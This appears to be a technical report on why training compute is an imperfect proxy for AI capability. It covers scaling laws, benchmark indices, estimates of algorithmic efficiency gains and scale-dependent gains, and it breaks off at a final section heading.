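# Why equal compute does not mean equal capability across AI architectures

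## What training compute is and how it relates to capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Lawmakers treat a high count as a sign of capability. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models above 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier models applies above 10^26. But two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in capability, because network design, data and training method determine how much each operation contributes.

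### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. In this report, FLOP always means a count of operations, while hardware makers use FLOPS to mean operations per second, a measure of a chip's speed. A slow cluster and a fast one perform the same number of FLOP to complete the same training run.

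A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and training adjusts the parameters until the model is good at predicting the next token. The architecture is the network's design, which determines how the parameters act on the tokens and in what order. Most large language models use some form of the transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017 that can use information from earlier tokens when processing each token.

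For a transformer, a short rule gives the training compute C from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the network multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about twice as many, or four. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over half the European threshold. A cluster that sustains 4 × 10^18 operations per second would finish training it in about 17 days.

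The rule is approximate. It leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another in long texts. For networks that use only some of their parameters on each token, N must count only those active parameters. The rule also covers only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning that follows in most current models.

The number of FLOPs used to train a model is only indirectly related to the harm it can do. Compute affects how well a model predicts text, better prediction tends to raise test scores, and high test scores may or may not mean that a model can do harm. Each of these relationships can hold or fail independently of the others, though people often treat them as one.

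### From compute to loss

Developers measure how well a model predicts text by its pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. The loss is calculated by doing this for every token in a text the model has not seen, taking the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averaging the results. A probability of one half gives a value of 0.69 and a probability of one in twenty gives 3.0, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

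A model's loss depends on the text it is measured on and how that text is split into tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's losses for its own models as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest. OpenAI measured these on computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose. The losses in the next paragraphs are near 2 because they were measured on other text, split into tokens differently, so they do not show that those models are worse.

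The best-known formula linking compute to loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this scaling law to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. Language is partly unpredictable (several words could reasonably follow "I really like"), and no amount of compute removes that. A/N^α is the penalty for having a network of finite size, and it shrinks as the network gains parameters. B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. The exponents α and β set how quickly the two penalties shrink as N and D grow.

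Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the five constants from 240 of the original runs, which they recovered from a published figure. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these numbers the formula can be applied to the model from the worked example, and to two others that use the same 6 × 10^24 FLOP but divide them differently between size and data:

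| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 0.072 | 0.037 | 1.926 |
| 240 billion | 4.2 trillion | 0.053 | 0.050 | 1.921 |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.032 | 0.085 | 1.935 |

The middle row is close to the best split the formula allows. The differences in loss between rows look small, but so do the gains from adding compute. With the best split, the reducible loss, which is the part above E, falls in proportion to C raised to the power −0.178, the scaling exponent. Ten times the compute therefore removes only about a third of the reducible loss, taking the total from 1.921 to 1.886. The bottom row uses twice as many operations as a well-split run would need to reach the same loss of 1.935.

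All of this depends on the five constants, which describe one family of dense transformers (networks that use every parameter on every token) trained in one way. A different architecture or training recipe has its own A, B, α and β, so the same C leads to a different L. Hoffmann and colleagues note that an earlier scaling study by Kaplan and colleagues used one fixed schedule for the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made during training, however long the run. On that evidence, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. When Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run, they found that both should grow at about the same rate. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite work in which better data shifted the best split towards larger models and fewer tokens.

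Even for a single architecture and recipe, the constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. The standard error on B is 1293, more than half of B itself. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that the original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while theirs imply about 20. For the 100-billion-parameter example, the original constants predict a loss of 1.850, while theirs predict 1.926. The difference between these two fits to largely the same experiments is more than twice the reduction in loss expected from a tenfold increase in compute. The example lies well outside the range of the experiments, where such formulas are least reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested this type of formula on runs larger than those used to fit it and found that its errors grew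 as the gap in compute widened.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Most claims about what a model can do are based on benchmarks rather than loss. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A small difference in loss can come with a large difference in benchmark score. To test their scaling law, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the training text. The re-estimated formula gives a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

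The relationship is not linear, though. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared loss with results on 12 tasks, using models from 300 million to 32 billion parameters with the same data, tokens and architecture. On some tasks, loss was a useful guide to results only below a certain level. Training text also affects scores. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports that models do better on a benchmark when its vocabulary resembles that of their training data, and that simple word statistics predict much of the effect.

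Any one benchmark is either too hard for old models or too easy for new ones, so the research group Epoch AI combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a technique borrowed from school testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. A statistical model estimates a capability for each AI model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%, and the slope sets how fast the expected score changes on either side of that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so a model at ECI 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch, when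 the index launched, 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in November 2026, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The highest score among the 242 models Epoch tracks is 173, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini* page. Scores can shift slightly whenever Epoch adds data and refits the whole scale. Epoch does not use compute to calculate the ECI, so comparing a model's ECI with its training compute is not circular.

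Capability, as measured by the ECI, can rise substantially while loss barely changes. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126 in Epoch AI's table of models, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scores 153. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss figures for the two are nearly the same. He attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period to training after pretraining and to the shift to models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of text, and it may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. But measurement error would have to be large for better pretraining to explain the 27-point gain.

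In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found a milder version of the same pattern in models that anyone can download. Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained versions of 19 reasoning models, adjusted it for their different tokens, and fitted the ECI to that loss and the release date, which together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a given loss, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the scores of the best open models rose overall. Loss is therefore a good guide to capability among models of the same period, but it becomes less reliable as their release dates get further apart.

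### From benchmark scores to danger

The relationship between test scores and danger is the least measured. Hong gave six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still fall short at work where instructions are vague and mistakes have serious consequences. Attacking a power grid or following a laboratory protocol for a pathogen resembles such work more than it resembles an exam.

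ECI can also understate a model's capability. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. A model built only for biology could be more useful to someone making a weapon than a general model with a far higher score. General models can also rank differently overall than in a particular field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but behind it on software, by 164 to 167. The software ranking may be more relevant to anyone worried about hacking. Developers can also tune a model to popular benchmarks, which raises its score without improving its other abilities as much.

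A model's risk depends not only on its abilities but also on who can use it, whether it refuses harmful requests, and how well its likely targets can defend themselves. If one copy of a model runs behind a monitored service and another is free to download, the two have the same training compute and benchmark scores but pose different risks.

### Where compute predicts well

Compute is still a reasonable predictor of capability in general. When a developer trains models of different sizes with the same method, the larger ones use more compute and nearly always score higher. In Epoch AI's table, the four LLaMA models that Meta released in February 2023, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, score 96, 100, 107 and 110. Alibaba's six Qwen2.5-Coder models range from half a billion to 32 billion parameters and score 87, 102, 107, 113, 116 and 119. The exceptions are small. For example, Llama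 2's 34-billion-parameter version scores one point below the 13-billion one, well within the uncertainty of both scores.

This regularity lets companies use cheap, small training runs to plan very expensive ones, and it means that a regulator who knows a model's compute and approximate date knows a good deal about the model. Compute also explains much of the longer history of progress. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied 231 language models and attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in pretraining to more compute and data, and 5 to 40% to better algorithms. Their estimate predates the heavy use of later training stages, and the effects of compute and methods were hard to separate because both had improved together for so long. They also noted that how much a new method helps depends on the scale at which it is used, which complicates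 any comparison between architectures.

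## How an efficiency gain is measured in compute

The training run in the earlier example, which divided its compute badly between model size and data, needed 6 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a loss of 1.935. A run with a good balance needs about half as many. Researchers express such a reduction as a compute-equivalent gain. If method A reaches some level of performance with C operations, and method B reaches the same level with C/f, the gain of B over A is f. Here f is about 2, and achieving it requires neither a new architecture nor better training text.

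Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a chosen reference method. Suppose method A needs 6 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain test score and method B needs 1.5 × 10^24, so B's gain over A is 4. A developer who uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP with method B has an effective compute of 4 × 6 × 10^24 = 2.4 × 10^25, because training an equally good model with method A would take that much. The developer has still performed only 6 × 10^24 operations, which is the number compared with a legal threshold.

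The last step of that calculation assumes that the gain is the same at every scale. The gain of 4 came from a comparison at one score, but the calculation applied it to a better model, where nobody had measured it. If the assumption holds, the curves of the two methods are parallel on a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that forecasts depend on the same assumption when they treat better methods and extra compute as interchangeable. If the curves have different slopes, the gain depends on scale, and a single figure for it holds only at the scale where someone measured it.

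Gains from separate improvements multiply if the improvements do not interfere with each other, so gains of 1.2×, 1.5× and 2× combine to 3.6×. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls these gains compute multipliers. He wrote in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes finds one of about 2×, and occasionally finds one of about 10× (quoted in Byrnes, 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*).

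### Retraining with one thing changed

The cleanest way to measure an efficiency gain is an ablation. Researchers take a complete training recipe, swap one component for an older or newer one, and train both versions at several compute budgets. They plot each version's performance against compute, and the gain is the distance between the two curves along the compute axis. Because the versions differ only in that component, it must be the cause of any difference beyond random variation between runs.

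Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied a similar idea to whole recipes. They retrained published image classifiers and counted the operations each one needed to become as accurate as AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. By 2019 the best needed 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Hardware that doubles in performance every two years would have improved about 11-fold over the same period. On a translation task, a transformer from 2017 matched a model from 2014 with 61 times less compute.

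The 44-fold gain depends on how much compute AlexNet's developers wasted in training it. If they had stopped after 62 passes through the training images, the measured gain would have been 30-fold, even though later networks had improved just as much.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, has produced comparable evidence for language models. Contestants train a small transformer, with about 124 million active parameters, to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) estimated the number of operations used for each record and found that nearly all the time saved came from performing fewer operations. Compared with OpenAI's 2019 training of GPT-2, the total efficiency gain by 2026 was a factor of roughly 30, or 1.6 per year. Better data, and better ways of using it, might contribute another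 factor of 10 and raise the annual factor to 2.2. The 2.2 figure is less certain because OpenAI published little about how it trained GPT-2.

Experiments are only as large as somebody will pay for. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of the winning tricks are unlikely to work in bigger models. In Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." An ablation also covers only the changes somebody thought to test. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) measured gains in small models that fell far short of the total that statistical studies imply, largely because the most important gains grow with scale.

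### Fitting a curve to published models

The alternative is to collect models that people have already trained and use statistics to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger budgets. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in the study mentioned earlier, which covers language models from 2012 to 2023. They gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests, and used the 231 for which they knew the date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the loss on one of three standard texts.

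They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and replaced the parameter count N and the token count D with effective versions that grow with the calendar:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates g_N and g_D describe how fast better methods increase effective parameters and effective data, and the regression finds the values that best fit all the losses. Because compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two rates. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

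The result was that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an earlier Epoch AI regression on about a hundred vision models, had found a halving time of 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months falls within that interval.

A regression includes every improvement that reached published models, even those nobody isolated in an experiment, and it uses models at the sizes people actually trained. It is much worse at separating the effects of different improvements. For instance, Ho and colleagues could not separate better algorithms from cleaner training text. They did estimate the transformer's contribution by letting the regression assign transformers a lower loss than other networks of the same size, date and amount of data. The difference was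 5.4%, which they converted into a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5.

Ho and colleagues' estimate of 8 months has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months in the preprint and a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months in the published version. A 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% interval from the same analysis, so the two must measure different things. The preprint's interval assumes that one formula is correct and covers only the uncertainty from noise in the data. But Ho and colleagues had tried about 90 variants, which differed, for example, in whether the scaling exponents could change over time, and several fitted almost equally well. The published interval pools estimates from a range of formulas, so it also covers uncertainty about which of them is right. With the preferred formula alone, the published version gives an estimate of 6.1 months, with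 an interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months.

Halving every 22 months is a 1.5-fold gain per year, and halving every 2 months is a 64-fold gain per year. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, the slower rate compounds to a 30-fold gain and the faster rate to more than 10^16. The second figure is absurd, and Ho and colleagues say there is reason to doubt the fastest rates. Their central estimate compounds to about 22,000, but they warn against taking even that literally because they observed no gain as large as 10,000 in the data.

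They also checked the estimate directly, without the regression. They picked two older models, found later ones with about the same loss, and compared how much compute each had used. The compute needed to reach the same loss halved about every 12 months in one case and every 17 months in the other. Both rates are slower than the central estimate but well within the published interval.

### Separating better methods from bigger budgets

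More data of the same kind would narrow the interval but would not remove bias. Because methods improved as compute budgets grew, a regression can attribute some of the gain from one to the other and still fit the data nearly as well.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a related problem. The regression assumes that all developers who publish in a given year have equally good methods, but some are ahead, and developers choose their budgets after seeing how well their methods do in small tests.

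Suppose two developers reach the same loss in the same year, one with good methods and a modest dataset, the other with poor methods and ten times the data. The regression doesn't account for methods, so the extra data appears to have no effect and the estimated exponent on data is too small. The regression then attributes improvements from larger datasets to the passage of time, so it overestimates efficiency progress. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, it underestimates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dates and dataset sizes. With a true rate of progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 93% when the correlation between quality of methods and dataset size was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5.

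Some evidence suggests that the regression overestimates the pace of progress. The exponent for data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the methods stay the same, but about 0.04 in the regression. The formula for the pace divides by this exponent, so with the experimental value, compute requirements would halve about nine times more slowly, every six years instead of every eight months. That is a gain of only 12% a year.

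Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", and the full factor of nine is probably too large. Ho and colleagues generally left out E, the part of the loss that no model can remove. Without E, a curve that levels off is fitted as if it fell towards zero, which lowers the estimated exponent for data. Omitting E also lowers the coefficient for time in the same proportion, so the ratio between them, which sets the estimated pace, hardly changes. Ho and colleagues report that including E made no practical difference to the halving time. At least part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.04 is therefore not evidence of bias.

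Anson Ho, a joint first author of the criticised study, accepts that its assumption is false and calls the objection potentially devastating. But Ho replies that other evidence also points to a severalfold annual gain. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, which is five years older, and does far better on MMLU. Ho derives a 2- to 5-fold annual gain from this comparison, using the way MMLU scores rise with compute in similar models. Selection bias can hardly explain the result, because the comparison holds compute fixed. But it covers only one pair of models and one benchmark, and the estimated gain includes the effect of better data as well as better algorithms.

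Byrnes gives little weight to the agreement between estimates because they measure different things. The estimates are the 8-month halving time, Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year, and a widely quoted figure of 3 times a year for the cost of running models. By Byrnes's rough count, improvements to the learning algorithm itself, excluding the transformer and its proper tuning, have gained less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year.

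### Estimates of the current pace

Newer studies use benchmark scores in place of loss, which lets them include some of the gains from later training stages. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and used it to estimate efficiency gains. To keep better methods from mixing with bigger budgets, they first measured the effect of compute within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four models trained by the same recipe. They described capability as

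capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the effect of compute and b is the quality of the methods. The average k was 0.168. Among models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The weak point is k, which rests on only 12 models. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives a gain of 4 a year, and using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20.

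*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) tracked how the smallest amount of compute any model needed to reach a given score fell between 2023 and 2025. The scores came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Across these scores, the median efficiency gain was 16× a year, and an average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores was 57× a year. Scher's overall estimate is 20× a year.

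| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Small language models with the same data, 2019–2026 | 1.6 | not given |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers as accurate as AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | not given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language models with equal pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Models that set capability records | 6 | 1 to 50 |
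| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Models with the best methods for their date | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| Anson Ho | All training stages, a personal best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | Cheapest model to reach a given score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 |

Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly compute requirements fall for something a model has already done. Progress at the frontier is instead how much better methods improve the best model at a fixed amount of compute. Catch-up tends to be faster because followers know the goal is within reach, often know how the leader got there, and can train on text that the leading model wrote. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the same company's Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months, with about a tenth of the training compute.

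Catch-up is also easier to measure, because it requires only dates, scores and compute estimates for real models. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing a counterfactual, such as what the methods of 2012 would achieve with a modern budget, and nobody will fund that experiment.

However, a catch-up rate can include savings that did not come from any new idea. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to reach a score of 45, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute. Grok 3 had used a lot of compute for its score, and methods did not improve that much in a week. The measured gain was a factor of 30,000 a year at a score of 45, but only a factor of 2 at a score of 50. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another model trained with a very large budget, lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16. Critics also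 pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, and that newer models reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Scher accepts these limitations, which all suggest that the estimate of 60 is too high.

The estimates also differ in what they count as a better method. The speedrun figure of 1.6 excludes better data by design, the 2.8 figure includes better data but covers only pretraining, and the higher figures include at least some later training. Anson Ho notes that a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, although the two designs are not very different. Ho suspects that better data explains much of the difference.

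The measured gain also depends on the reference method. Suppose an architecture from 2017 saves more compute the larger the training run. A study that compares each year's models with an older architecture will then find a growing gain as budgets rise, even if nobody invents anything after 2017. If the gain grew from 5-fold to 50-fold over seven years, it would look like steady progress of almost 40% a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how this could have made one old improvement look like a series of new ones.

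Other figures concern the compute a model uses to answer questions. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about 3. Byrnes contrasts this figure with the two for training. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combined one such estimate with three for training and arrived at a gain of about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli wanted to know how much work a fixed stock of chips can do, so the efficiency of running models mattered most.

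Policy documents draw on different parts of this literature. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a gain of roughly a factor of 2 to 6 a year, which is close to what the preprint's narrower interval implies. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses how falling requirements weaken compute-based rules, gives a factor of 3 to 60. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for estimating how soon others could reproduce a dangerous model, and small differences in it compound quickly. Over three years, a gain of a factor of 2.5 a year would cut the compute needed by a factor of 16, while a factor of 20 a year would cut it by a factor of 8,000.

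## Why transformers gain more over recurrent networks at larger scale

The switch from recurrent networks to transformers, which began in 2017, is the clearest known case of an efficiency gain that depends on scale. To reach the same loss as a recurrent network, a transformer needs about a seventh of the compute in a tiny training run and may need less than a hundredth in a large one.

### How each network processes text

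A recurrent network processes text one token at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which it updates with each new token and uses to predict the next one. The standard version before 2017 was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which keeps a second list, the cell, as a longer-lasting memory. Three small calculations with trained parameters, called gates, control the cell. The forget gate sets how much of each number in the cell stays, the input gate sets how much new information enters, and the output gate sets how much of the cell passes into the hidden state.

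The two lists stay the same length however long the text is, so they must hold everything from earlier tokens that later predictions will need. Suppose a medical report gives a patient's surname in its first sentence and uses it again 500 tokens later. The name has to survive 500 updates, and if each preserved 99% of the information, less than 1% would be left. Training can push the forget gate closer to 100%, but a number that keeps its old value cannot also store something new.

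Training has the same problem in reverse, because learning from a wrong guess at the surname requires tracing the error back through all 500 updates, and the signal can fade on the way. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) calls this distance the credit assignment path length. It grows in proportion to the length of the text in ordinary recurrent training, but is constant in a transformer.

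A transformer connects tokens directly, through a calculation called attention. In the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, each layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The layer then combines the values of the current token and all earlier ones:

output = Σ weight_i × v_i, where the weights are softmax(q · k_i / √d)

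The product q · k_i is a score for how well the current token's query matches the key of token i. Dividing the scores by the square root of the key length d keeps them in a workable range, and softmax turns them into weights that add up to one. If the surname's key matches the query well, the surname gets a large weight, whether it is 5 tokens back or 500. A small network then processes each token's result separately, and the next layer repeats these steps.

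Transformers also make better use of chips that do many calculations at once. All the training text is available from the start, so a transformer can predict every token in a passage at the same time, using a mask to hide later tokens from each position. An LSTM must finish token 499 before it can begin token 500. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight chips.

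A compute-equivalent gain counts operations, not time. Parallel processing made large training runs practical, but it can't explain why a transformer needs fewer operations than a recurrent network to reach the same loss. That saving has to come from better use of the text and the parameters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence of this. It found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but could not match them on later tokens.

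### Why the gain grows with compute

Suppose that the reducible loss of each method, the part above E that training can remove, falls as a power of compute:

L_A = k_A × C^(−a)

L_B = k_B × C^(−b)

A is the older method and B the newer one, and b is greater than a, so B's loss falls faster. To find the gain at a given budget C for method A, let C_B be the compute that B needs to reach the same loss:

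k_B × C_B^(−b) = k_A × C^(−a)

Solving for C_B gives

C_B = (k_B/k_A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b)

The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two budgets:

C/C_B = (k_A/k_B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the last exponent is zero, so C drops out and the gain is constant. If b is larger, the gain grows without limit as C increases, so no single multiplier describes it. At small budgets the gain can be below 1, meaning the older method is better.

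*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, gives measured values of k_A = 39.7 and a = 0.067 for an LSTM, and k_B = 86.2 and b = 0.093 for a modern transformer. The exponent 1 − a/b is then about 0.28, and the gain is roughly 0.00024 × C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.9.

| LSTM's compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Transformer's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
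|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 3.36 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7 |
| 10^17 | 2.88 | 7.4 × 10^15 | 14 |
| 10^19 | 2.12 | 2.0 × 10^17 | 49 |
| 10^22 | 1.33 | 3.0 × 10^19 | 340 |

Only the first two rows are close to the scale of the experiments. The rest assume that both lines stay straight.

The gain also depends on which model's budget is the starting point. The last row starts with an LSTM trained on 10^22 FLOP. If we start instead with a transformer trained on 10^22 FLOP, the same two formulas imply that an LSTM would need about 3 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, a gain of more than 3,000. Both gains are correct, but they compare different pairs of models, so anyone who multiplies a model's training compute by the gain to get its effective compute has to choose between them.

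### The MIT experiments

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations on a 3.6-million-parameter transformer. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.87 when they moved the normalisation step, which keeps the network's internal values in a stable range, from after each calculation to before it. Using the AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent gave a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding token order gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed efficiency by less than 5%.

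Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer, gives a predicted combined gain of 21.7, but the modern transformer's measured gain over the LSTM was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than in the original Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

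It is uncertain how much the gains from changes made to transformers after 2017 overlap. The separate gains multiply to 3.55. The combined gain was 1.33 when the researchers compared fitted curves, but 2.7 when they compared individual training runs, which is not very far from 3.55.

The next experiments trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. To reach a reducible loss of 3.4 (a total loss of 5.3, including the irreducible 1.9), the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a reducible loss of 2.5 (a total of 4.4), it needed 29 times as much. At 2017 compute levels, the fitted curves give about a 77-fold gain for the transformer.

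Most other changes showed no such growth. A transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern one. By the formula above, that difference raises the gain by only about 10% for every tenfold increase in compute. Changing the optimizer also left the exponent nearly the same.

Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM. It has three parts:

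- The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352.
- A better split of compute between parameters and data, which developers adopted after 2022, accounts for 3.7.
- Everything else accounts for 2.6, including an estimate of 2 for mixture of experts that Gundlach and colleagues took from other studies.

The effects of the first two parts grow with scale. Together they account for a factor of 1,309, or 88% of the total on a log scale, which suits gains that multiply. The second part is calculated from published scaling laws and assumes that developers followed the old advice until the new advice appeared. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders don't know which advice the developers of many models followed.

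The total of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate it was meant to explain. Better training text, improved tokenizers, many small changes that the study left out, or an error in the slopes could account for the difference.

Small developers gained much less from the same decade of research. At 10^16 FLOP, better methods may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, while Moore's law would have made hardware about 32 times better over ten years.

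### How the reference method changes the measured pace

Gundlach and colleagues quantify how rising budgets can make one old improvement look like steady progress. They consider a series of transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. The training budget grows 4.1-fold each year, as it has for notable models, but the method never changes.

An analyst who compares each new model with an LSTM finds that efficiency improves by about 63% a year, so the measured gain grows more than 11-fold in five years. Another analyst compares the same models with dense transformers and finds that the gain stays at 2x, so the measured rate of progress is zero. Neither analyst has made a mistake. The first analyst's figure reflects growing compute budgets and a switch of architecture that happened before the series began.

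A growth rate measured against an old method is therefore a poor basis for a forecast. The rate can stay high as long as budgets keep growing, even though a developer who already uses transformers gains only what the extra compute provides. If budgets stop growing, this kind of measured progress stops too.

Whether this explains the earlier regression by Ho and colleagues is disputed. A commenter on Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that the regression includes many models from after 2018, with different dates and compute budgets. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the regression should in principle have found no progress, although the close correlation between date and compute makes its results very noisy. Byrnes reports that Anson Ho has some minor objections to the MIT study but accepts its main point about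 how the regression treats gains that depend on scale.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

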